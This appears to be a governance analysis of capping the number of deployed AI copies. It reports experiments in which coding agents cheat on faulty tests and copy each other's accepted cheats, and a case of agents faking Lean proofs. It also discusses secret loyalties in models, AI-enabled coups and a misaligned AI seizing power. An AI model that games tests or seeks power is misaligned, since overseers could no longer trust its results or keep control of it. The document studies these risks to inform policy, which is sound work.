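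Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless expects attackers to benefit more from AI in the short term. He argues in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if its agent breaks things, whereas a company has to keep its systems running. In late November, American policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to patch weaknesses AI had found, according to CyberScoop.

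Defenders and attackers are also both short of people. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, which reported that breaches had risen by 30% to 100%. Some were turning victims away. One of them, the Israeli company Sygnia, reached its limit when a client called on 29 October, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Some attackers have launched so many attacks that they are too busy to collect the ransoms, according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*. Harm can therefore grow more slowly than the number of attacks if criminals still have to do part of the work, and faster if victims need human help to recover.

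This evidence doesn't separate the effect of numbers from that of ability, because the models were improving over the same months. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. But the attacks the NCSC described in November used known weaknesses and cheap models, so scale and cost probably explain much of that earlier rise.

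A deployment budget is poorly suited to this problem. A thousand copies of a model as large as K3.1 Pro need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents, less than a hundredth of a percent of the world's total, and many attackers use smaller models. A cap on the leading developers wouldn't affect criminals who run open models on rented chips. A national cap might raise the price of inference for everyone, but a gang that expects a large ransom can pay more than most legitimate users. A budget that also limited defensive work could make the problem worse.

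### Shared flaws and copied cheating

Copies of a model share its flaws, so they can cause harm together even without sharing a goal. Suppose 1,000 clerks each independently make a serious mistake on 1% of days. Together they will make about ten mistakes a day, and almost never more than twenty. Now replace them with 1,000 copies of a model that all make the same serious mistake when a certain unusual input arrives, which happens on 1% of days. The average is still ten a day, but the copies go months without a mistake and then make 1,000 at once.

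Real copies fall somewhere between failing independently and all failing together, since they see different inputs and their outputs vary at random. But any office that plans for the average number of errors will be badly unprepared when many copies fail at once. Having one copy check another's work may not help if both have the same blind spot. The danger depends on how many copies of one model do the same kind of job. Running 1,000 copies in each of 100 unrelated jobs is safer in this respect than running 100,000 in one.

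Copies that read each other's work can also pick up bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task's grading. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks for passing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example with code that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test required.

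Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submitted code, labeled to show what the automatic check had accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Much of the effect seems to come from the apparent approval. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents given an empty record without the sentence, 4 cheated. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated, perhaps because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test.

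Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no submission was labelled "accepted". On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

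The most relevant result for a deployment budget may be that team size alone had almost no effect on cheating. When agents had no teammates' work to look at, none of 155 cheated in teams of seven and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256. But a larger team has more chances to produce a first cheat. If each agent has a 1% chance of cheating unprompted, a team of seven contains at least one cheater about 7% of the time and a team of 256 about 92% of the time. If all the agents read the same record, the first cheat can then reach all of them. More copies could therefore make widespread cheating more likely even if no copy becomes more likely to cheat on its own.

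The same thing may not happen in every large group of agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. On the second network problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The result also depends heavily on the model. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit also didn't pass easily to a new agent. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

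Warnings also worked well if they came early. In one experiment without acceptance labels, a single cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Something similar has happened outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 agents that had to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

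The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another case, in which cheating seems to have spread through a message board. It cautions that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of what looks like contagion may therefore come from a flaw that many agents share. Vaid's experiments are stronger evidence of contagion, because Vaid chose which agents saw a cheat.

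These harms are more a reason to limit which copies can read each other's work than to limit total inference. If ten thousand copies work in separate teams of ten, a copy can't pass a cheat beyond its own team, but it could if all the copies shared one library.

### A workforce that doesn't refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection and let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

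"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which AI makes it easier for a small group to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. This depends most directly on the number of copies, because a ruler who wants to do without 100,000 officials needs enough copies to do their work. People inside an AI project could build in secret loyalties that tests don't find, and these become more dangerous as more institutions use the compromised model. A small group could also get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, but this has little to do with a limited model.

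Mass surveillance requires no unusual intelligence, and its computing needs can be modest. Suppose a government wants to read everything that 50 million adults write or say near a microphone, at 10,000 words per person per day. A person reading ten words per second for 40 hours gets through 1.4 million words a week, so the job would take about 2.4 million full-time readers, many of whom would have friends and relatives among the people they were spying on. K3.1 Pro would have to process 5.8 million tokens per second, which would take about 12,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency assumed earlier, not counting the work of turning speech into text. A smaller model would need fewer.

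Taking power by force is much harder for a limited model. Copies on a server can't arrest anyone or hold a building, so a coup would still need soldiers or a large number of robots and armed drones. The argument is therefore weaker when applied to a sudden seizure of power today than when applied to a leader who already controls the police and wants to depend on fewer people.

AI systems may also refuse to help with a coup if their developer trains them to. Since all copies have the same weights, they would tend to refuse in the same situations, which could make this a stronger safeguard than a divided civil service. But it is also easier to remove, because whoever controls the weights can retrain the model once and change the behaviour of every copy.

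According to a comment on the LessWrong page for *AI-Enabled Coups*, plotters would also have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it in the meantime. A coup attempt might therefore make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. That risk might deter careful plotters, but it makes any attempt by careless ones worse for everyone else.

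The danger here depends on how many copies one group controls compared with everyone else. A budget that halved every actor's inference would leave the largest actor's relative advantage unchanged. If the budget exempted the government or the army, it would increase their advantage. A cap on each company could help against a plot by a company's leaders if someone independent enforced it, but it would do little against a president who controls the regulator.

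### Which number each harm depends on

These dangers point to different caps, and a cap designed for one can miss another.

| Harm | Number that matters | Most suitable cap | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIs overpower people | Copies working together, or all copies if different developers' models ally | Total inference, combined with a limit on chips | Escaped copies on idle or stolen chips |
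| Criminals attack at scale | Copies available to attackers | Total inference, and only by raising its price | Open models on small clusters |
| Many copies fail at once | Copies of one model doing the same kind of job | Copies of each model in critical work | Different models with the same flaw |
| Cheating spreads | Copies that read each other's work | Copies in each connected system | Work passed between systems, for example through public code |
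| A small group takes power | Copies held by one actor, relative to others | Inference for each actor, including governments | An actor that controls the enforcer |

Suppose a country permits a total of ten million copies. If one company runs all of them, the country complies with its cap, but that company's leaders have an enormous workforce. If the country also limits each company to one million, ten companies can still run ten million between them. The company limit helps prevent a power grab, as long as the companies don't conspire, but it does nothing to prevent an alliance between their models. A third rule, that no more than 1,000 copies may share a record, would slow the spread of cheating without changing either total, but it would also forbid some useful large projects.

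The right size for any of these caps is much less clear than its type. Karnofsky's scenario involves hundreds of millions of copies, whereas mass surveillance of a medium-sized country might take 12,000 H100-equivalents and a damaging criminal campaign perhaps 1,000. The five large American developers each had at least 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A cap low enough to prevent the surveillance or the criminal campaign on its own would therefore shut down almost all of their ordinary business. A cap about the size of a large developer's fleet can address only the harms that need very many copies, mainly an AI takeover by force of numbers and the replacement of a large part of a state's workforce.

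## Do more copies do proportionally more work?

Cutting the number of copies by 99% cuts their total work by 99% only if each copy's contribution doesn't depend on how many others there are. This condition roughly holds for separate jobs, such as answering different customers or attacking different companies. It usually fails when many copies work on one problem, because they repeat each other's ideas, spend effort on coordination and wait for the same results.

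A common way to describe this is to make the output of *N* copies proportional to

*N*^λ

where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many copies do twice as much work, and if λ is 0, extra copies add nothing. If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundredfold cut in copies cuts output only tenfold.

| λ | Output left after a hundredfold cut in copies | Cut in copies needed to reduce output tenfold |
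| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 10-fold |
| 0.75 | 3% | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100-fold |
| 0.25 | 32% | 10,000-fold |

A low λ weakens a deployment budget, but it also makes cheating less rewarding. At λ = 0.5, a developer that secretly runs twice as many copies as its budget allows gets only 41% more output.

λ usually falls as copies are added, so no single power law describes real work at every scale. One reason is that some steps can't begin until others have finished. If 5% of a job has to happen in sequence, a hundred copies finish it about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams of language models with fixed assignments gained speed roughly as the classic laws of distributed computing predict.

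### Many tries and a checker

A model that rarely solves a problem may still solve it if it tries often enough and something can pick out the right answer. If each try independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When a single try has a 0.1% chance, ten tries give a 1% chance, a hundred give 9.5%, a thousand give 63% and five thousand give 99%. The chance at first grows almost in proportion to the number of tries and then levels off, so λ starts near 1 and falls towards 0.

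*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. A DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it solved 56% at least once, more than the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system of the time.

If each attempt had a 15.9% chance on every problem, the formula predicts that 25 attempts would have solved about 99% of them. The actual result was much lower because the model's chances differed greatly from problem to problem, and on many they must have been close to zero. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that scores like these rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of samples, at least between about 20% and 80%. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying the number of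 samples again. In the DeepSeek experiment, each tenfold increase in attempts raised the share of problems solved by about 17 percentage points on average.

The gains from extra samples depend on a reliable checker. Without an automatic test, a system can choose the most common answer or ask a second model to score the answers, but *Large Language Monkeys* found that both methods stop improving after several hundred samples. Suppose one answer in a thousand is right, and the checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Only about 9% of the answers that pass will be right, and taking more samples doesn't change that share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and that adding more AI judges can make matters worse if the judges miss the same errors.

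Copies of one model aren't independent either. If the answers of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then *N* copies provide as much independent evidence as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine, and no number of copies is worth more than ten.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured the variety of answers in teams of up to 30 small models. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 agents that debated produced hardly more variety than one. On hard arithmetic, 30 agents that only reconsidered their own answers produced about as much variety as six independent agents, while 30 that debated produced less than two independent agents would. Mixing models from different developers increased variety, but changing how the agents communicated did not. Among agents that didn't debate,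 variety grew roughly as the fourth root of their number, so ten thousand times as many agents would provide about ten times as much variety. However, variety of answers isn't the same as useful work, and much larger models may behave differently.

### What extra inference is worth in training compute

A developer can instead use more inference compute to let each copy think for longer. According to research that Ord cites, ten times more inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute. His rule of thumb, in Forethought's essay on inference scaling, is that each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude). For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

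MIRI's August 2026 analysis finds almost the same rate, with a tenfold reduction in training compute requiring about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. But the data point behind this figure suggests a smaller increase. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, which is 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more. Models trained with less compute also tend to be smaller, so each token probably takes less compute to generate.

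Using more tokens improves a model's results only up to a plateau, which MIRI found in every half-year of model releases it examined. Newer models can generally make good use of more tokens before reaching it. The gain from each extra token also depends on the task. MIRI compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on another test, tau2-bench. Letting a weak model think for longer is therefore a poor substitute for using a strong one on some of the hardest work.

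A cap on total inference compute does little to stop a developer from using a lot of compute on a few problems. If one task in a million gets 10,000 times the usual compute, the total rises by only 1%.

Higher spending per task also doesn't always mean that returns are falling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a month-long project should need more tokens than an hour's work. If the AI costs the same fraction of a person's wages on both, the developer isn't using the extra inference to buy extra ability.

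### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately, and in others they debated as equals, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. Each team had about the same total compute as the single agent, so the experiment measured the effect of splitting a fixed amount of compute.

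| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and team types, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3%. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make an object by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Teams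 also tended to do worse than a single agent when it already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though office tasks were a partial exception.

Coordination grew faster than team size. The number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) rose roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. Even if output had grown in proportion to the number of agents, it would have grown only as about the 0.6 power of the number of turns. This matters because a deployment budget limits all the compute agents use, including what they use to communicate with each other. But the estimate comes from very small teams of 2025 models, so it is weak evidence about a well-organised group of thousands.

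Later experiments increased total compute along with the number of agents. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 100 agents, each running for twelve hours, on twelve tasks that included writing faster chip software, formalising mathematics and exploiting a browser. An automatic scorer picked the best result. When the agents worked alone, the first 20 achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. When they worked as one team, 100 agents did worse than 64 on all four tasks where the study tried large teams.

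Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on ten of the twelve tasks, and by an average of 27% across all twelve. In formalising a theorem by Carleson, the best lone agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. The model had only 27 billion parameters, yet at equal cost, teams of its agents beat OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a standard result about the best of many samples. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* samples is approximately

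μ + σ√(2 ln *N*)

Working in a small team raises the mean, and running several teams raises the chance of an unusually good result. But the gain from running more teams grows extremely slowly. By this formula, cutting the number of independent samples from 10,000 to 100 lowers the expected best score by only about 1.3 standard deviations. A compute budget would therefore barely worsen the best result on a problem like this, though it would sharply limit how many such problems a developer could attempt at once.

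Results from other experiments vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what they count as output. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 to 20 agents running OpenAI's o3-mini raised total output by about 82%, equivalent to a λ of 0.86. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) instead measured the quality of results and found it no better with 256 agents than with 64. About 45% of the 256 agents chose to do nothing. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent, and that coordination overhead dominated in larger teams.

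Better organisation can raise these returns without new chips. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search for better solutions by repeatedly improving earlier ones. Single agents, several agents working separately, and teams all stalled as their records grew, because the agents made smaller and smaller changes. On a programming contest problem, a stalled team of four improved its best score by 1.4% when it carried on as before. When the agents instead wiped their memories and kept only the best solution so far, the score improved by 9.2%, at about 60% of the cost. A regulator that measured λ for this team before the change would have badly underestimated what the team could do with its compute.

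### More researchers or more experiments?

AI research is the most important case, because copies that speed it up can help to produce better copies. Besides thinking, researchers have to try their ideas, usually by training models, which takes chips. If a million automated researchers have to wait for the same chips, most of them may achieve very little.

*ENPIRE* (2026) describes a favourable case in robotics. Adding research agents drastically reduced the time needed to find a good training method, but each agent had its own robot for testing ideas, so capacity for experiments grew with the number of agents. The gain would presumably have been much smaller if the agents had shared one robot.

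The gain from running more copies also depends on how they are coordinated. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), parallel research agents without assigned work kept building the same feature. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and specialised produced chip software whose running time was 2% to 28% shorter than that of software from agents working independently. When Tan and colleagues had agents improve the training of a small language model, four working separately did no better than one with the same total budget.

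Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck from company data. In their model, the quality of AI algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

where *K* is research compute, *L* is cognitive labor from people and AI copies, and *F* combines the two into research effort. The exponent φ describes whether further improvements get easier or harder to find, λ is the penalty for working in parallel, and θ is a constant. The dispute is mostly about *F*. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more labor can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many copies join in.

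Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a σ of 2.58, which means labor and compute are good substitutes. But frontier models were also growing, and if research requires experiments close to the size of the largest models, each useful experiment was becoming more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

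These estimates rest on just 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, which the second estimate depends on. They acknowledge that the assumption could make that estimate badly wrong.

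Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute will probably not be a severe bottleneck early on. He uses a standard economic formula in which research speed is

*Y* = [0.5*K*^ρ + 0.5*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In this formula, ρ measures how well labor can replace compute (it is unrelated to the correlation between copies). When ρ is zero there is no ceiling, and the more negative it is, the tighter the bottleneck. The following table applies the formula with compute held fixed and today's labor and research speed each set to 1.

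| ρ | Speed with 100 times the labor | Speed with 10,000 times the labor | Ceiling | Slowdown if a cap cuts labor from 10,000 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None | 10-fold |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 | 4.7-fold |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 | 2.6-fold |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 1.4-fold |

Sceptics have used a value of −0.4, which comes from American manufacturing. Davidson replies that such estimates cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas automated research could multiply labor by many thousands. He adds that the estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. A value of −0.4 would mean that unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress less than sixfold. He finds this implausible because such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early.

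Davidson adds that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could object that only experiments close to frontier size count. Davidson responds that the world's capacity to run those has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck but a weaker one against a partial bottleneck, because companies also hired many more researchers over those years.

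Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI software improves at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. His case against lower values of ρ relies heavily on researchers' intuitions about what they could do with unlimited help, so his numbers are best treated as informed guesses.

Evidence since then hasn't settled the dispute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute as mixed and cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. Progress would accelerate if *r* stayed above 1. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calculates that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input, which cuts the returns to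 labor about threefold, to below 1. At that share, a hundredfold cut in researchers would slow research 4.6-fold if experiment compute stayed the same. The post proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams, which would provide far better evidence than company accounts.

Besides compute for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other things that could hold copies back: the human labor needed for work that AI can't do and the compute needed to train the next model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace each other, so the tasks that still need people can slow everything else.

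If the sceptics are right that experiments are the bottleneck, an inference budget that limits the number of automated researchers protects against a danger that is already limited, and it would be more useful to cap the compute used for experiments. If Davidson is right, the number of researchers matters much more, and a cap on inference could slow research substantially.

### Speed against numbers

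Some people expect the speed of each copy to matter more than the number of copies. Much research is a chain of steps that each depend on the last, so even a thousand copies can't do the tenth step until the ninth is finished. A copy no cleverer than a person but 50 times as fast could do ten years of such reasoning in about ten weeks.

However, current agents make poor use of extra time. On one machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's session from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, whereas two agents sharing notes for six hours gained 5.4 points. Memory resets like those of Tan and colleagues may help. Some work that looks sequential can run in parallel. In *W&D* (2026), research agents that used several tools at once got better results in fewer turns. Fast thinking also doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a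 week.

A cap on total compute still lets a developer run fewer, faster copies. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured on the B300 (26 times fewer copies for about seven times the speed), a developer whose cap allows a million slow copies could run about 38,000 fast ones instead. If output is proportional to speed and to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of copies, the switch increases output whenever λ is below about 0.6. Under a rule that counts copies, it would register as a 96% reduction, even though the research might go faster.

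The cap would still reduce how many fast copies the developer could run, but this would do little to slow research if the work is mostly sequential. At λ = 0.2, a hundredfold cut in compute slows research only 2.5-fold. To slow it further, a regulator would have to limit how fast each copy may run or how much compute the copies may use for experiments.

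## How would a budget for a single developer work?

Neither of the two most detailed designs caps everything a developer runs. Anthony Aguirre's design limits how fast one connected AI system may compute. The AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, would limit the share of a developer's chips used to build better AI and have much of the rest serve customers.

### A speed limit for one system

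*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), proposes two hard limits to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. No more than 10^27 FLOP may go into any AI output, and no system may run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. A model that exceeds either limit would be prohibited until an international agreement raises that limit. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from AI.

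Both limits need a rule for which computation to count. The appendixes to *Keep The Future Human* base the rule on a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result could have changed a given output. For a finished report, this includes the computation used to write it, to train the model that wrote it, and to run any other model that supplied data or input. The graph extends back through those other models in the same way, stopping wherever a person significantly changed the input. If it is unclear whether a computation belongs in the graph, it is counted.

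The inference rate is the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time between outputs. If 1,000 agents work together for a day on a report, each using 10^13 FLOP/s, the rate is 10^16 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of the limit.

The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is very high. A note in Keep The Future Human equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, so the limit is about 100,000 H100s. By the earlier estimate, that many chips could run roughly 107,000 copies of K3.1 Pro. The same note equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 100 B200s, which would put the limit at 10,000 B200s, but the B200 rating used earlier would put it at 40,000. The note's B200 figure is probably for simpler 4-bit operations, which newer chips do about four times as fast, so the law would have to specify the kind of operation.

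For a system that works for a long time without human help, the 10^27 FLOP limit also acts as a budget. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and runs many copies of it on one project at the full 10^20 FLOP/s. If each step builds on the last, the project reaches the limit after 58 days, unless a person makes a significant change to its input.

Neither limit restricts how many separate systems a developer may run. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supported about 17 systems at the full speed limit, and the fleet it may have by the end of 2026 could support about 70. Copies belong to the same system only if the work of one can affect the output of another. A hundred thousand agents that share a code library form one system, but a hundred thousand conversations with different customers don't. This definition suits the danger of cheating that spreads between copies,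 but it doesn't limit the total number of copies.

For a model running at a steady rate, the appendixes blur the distinction by using the speed of the whole cluster to approximate the inference rate. A cluster of 200,000 H100s that serves unrelated customers would break the limit under this approximation, although no single answer comes close to it under the full definition. A regulator would have to choose between the approximation and the full definition.

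Because AI now writes so much of the world's text and code, a developer could exceed 10^27 FLOP under the full definition without knowing it. Read literally, the definition says that if an agent uses a software library written by another company's AI, the compute behind that AI counts toward the agent's total, unless a person significantly changed the library before the agent used it.

A company-wide cap would need little reporting beyond what Aguirre proposes. In Aguirre's example of how a government might introduce the limits, whoever has custody of the hardware reports all the computation done on it. Those reports would provide roughly the figure needed for a company-wide budget, but Aguirre's plan sets no limit on that figure.

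### A ceiling for research and a floor for customers

The AI Futures Project wants to slow the development of more capable AI, which it calls "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests requiring American developers to spend at least 70% of their compute on external inference and at least 25% on safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, which covers training, experiments and the AI agents that help with both.

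Because safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research, the proposal would require a developer to publish the code and results of work done on its safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A developer that used this compute to make its models more capable would fund the work alone while every competitor benefited. But researchers might then keep the company's best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the experiments less useful. Lifland and colleagues would start with a minimum safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

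Dean and Larsen's November plan replaces the two minimums with a single cap of 15% on the share of a developer's compute that may go to capabilities research. The developer logs every job its chips run, with the hours used, the type of chip, the person or customer responsible and, for inference, whether the output feeds into training. It converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Outside auditors check the totals, and the developer then publishes them, perhaps every two weeks.

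The ceiling covers experiments and internal agents as well as large training runs, because if a rule only delays training runs, researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Progress could then come in a sudden burst when regulators let training resume, and other countries could steal the unused methods.

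"Capabilities research" still needs a definition. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) describes the simplest definition as one that counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exclude some safety work and product development, but would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI. They also exclude activities that use very little compute. That makes sense for a rule about compute, but it means the rule wouldn't cover testing a clever idea that needs only a few chips.

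### A delay of about a year

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% ceiling from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

The group makes such projections with its AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress. For the August minimums, the group assumed that the restrictions would start once AI had fully automated software engineering. It also assumed that 5% of compute would go to capabilities research, and that discoveries from safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

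Simple arithmetic gives a delay close to the November estimate. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work takes 66% of a company's compute before the limit, so a 15% limit cuts it by a factor of 4.4. But the company's total compute keeps growing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of it will equal the original 66% after about 13 months. From then on, the company has as much compute for capabilities work as it would have had 13 months earlier without the limit. With threefold growth, the lag is 16 months.

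The delay would be shorter if the explosion were already close. Suppose the explosion happens once a company has done a certain total amount of research computing, and would otherwise be six months away. With fourfold growth, the ceiling would then delay it by about nine months. But this arithmetic ignores that a company whose research slows down also has weaker AI systems to help with the next step, which would lengthen the delay.

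Either way, a percentage ceiling allows more capabilities research as the company buys chips. For every 100 chips it adds, it may use 15 more for that research, provided it uses the other 85 for something else. A fixed limit in FLOP/s wouldn't give developers this reason to expand.

### Almost the opposite of a deployment budget

The AI Futures Project's design restricts the copies that work inside the company and encourages the company to run more copies for everyone else. In the strictest version, which is the first step in the August plan, the government could pause AI development by requiring companies to spend all their compute on external inference. The developer would then do no capabilities research and would run as many copies for customers as its chips and demand allowed.

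This is deliberate, because Westover and Sheffield value external access for spreading both power and knowledge of what the models can do. The think tank IFP makes a similar proposal that would apply only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. Companies would then have an incentive to move compute and staff away from the risky research, for instance towards inference and new applications.

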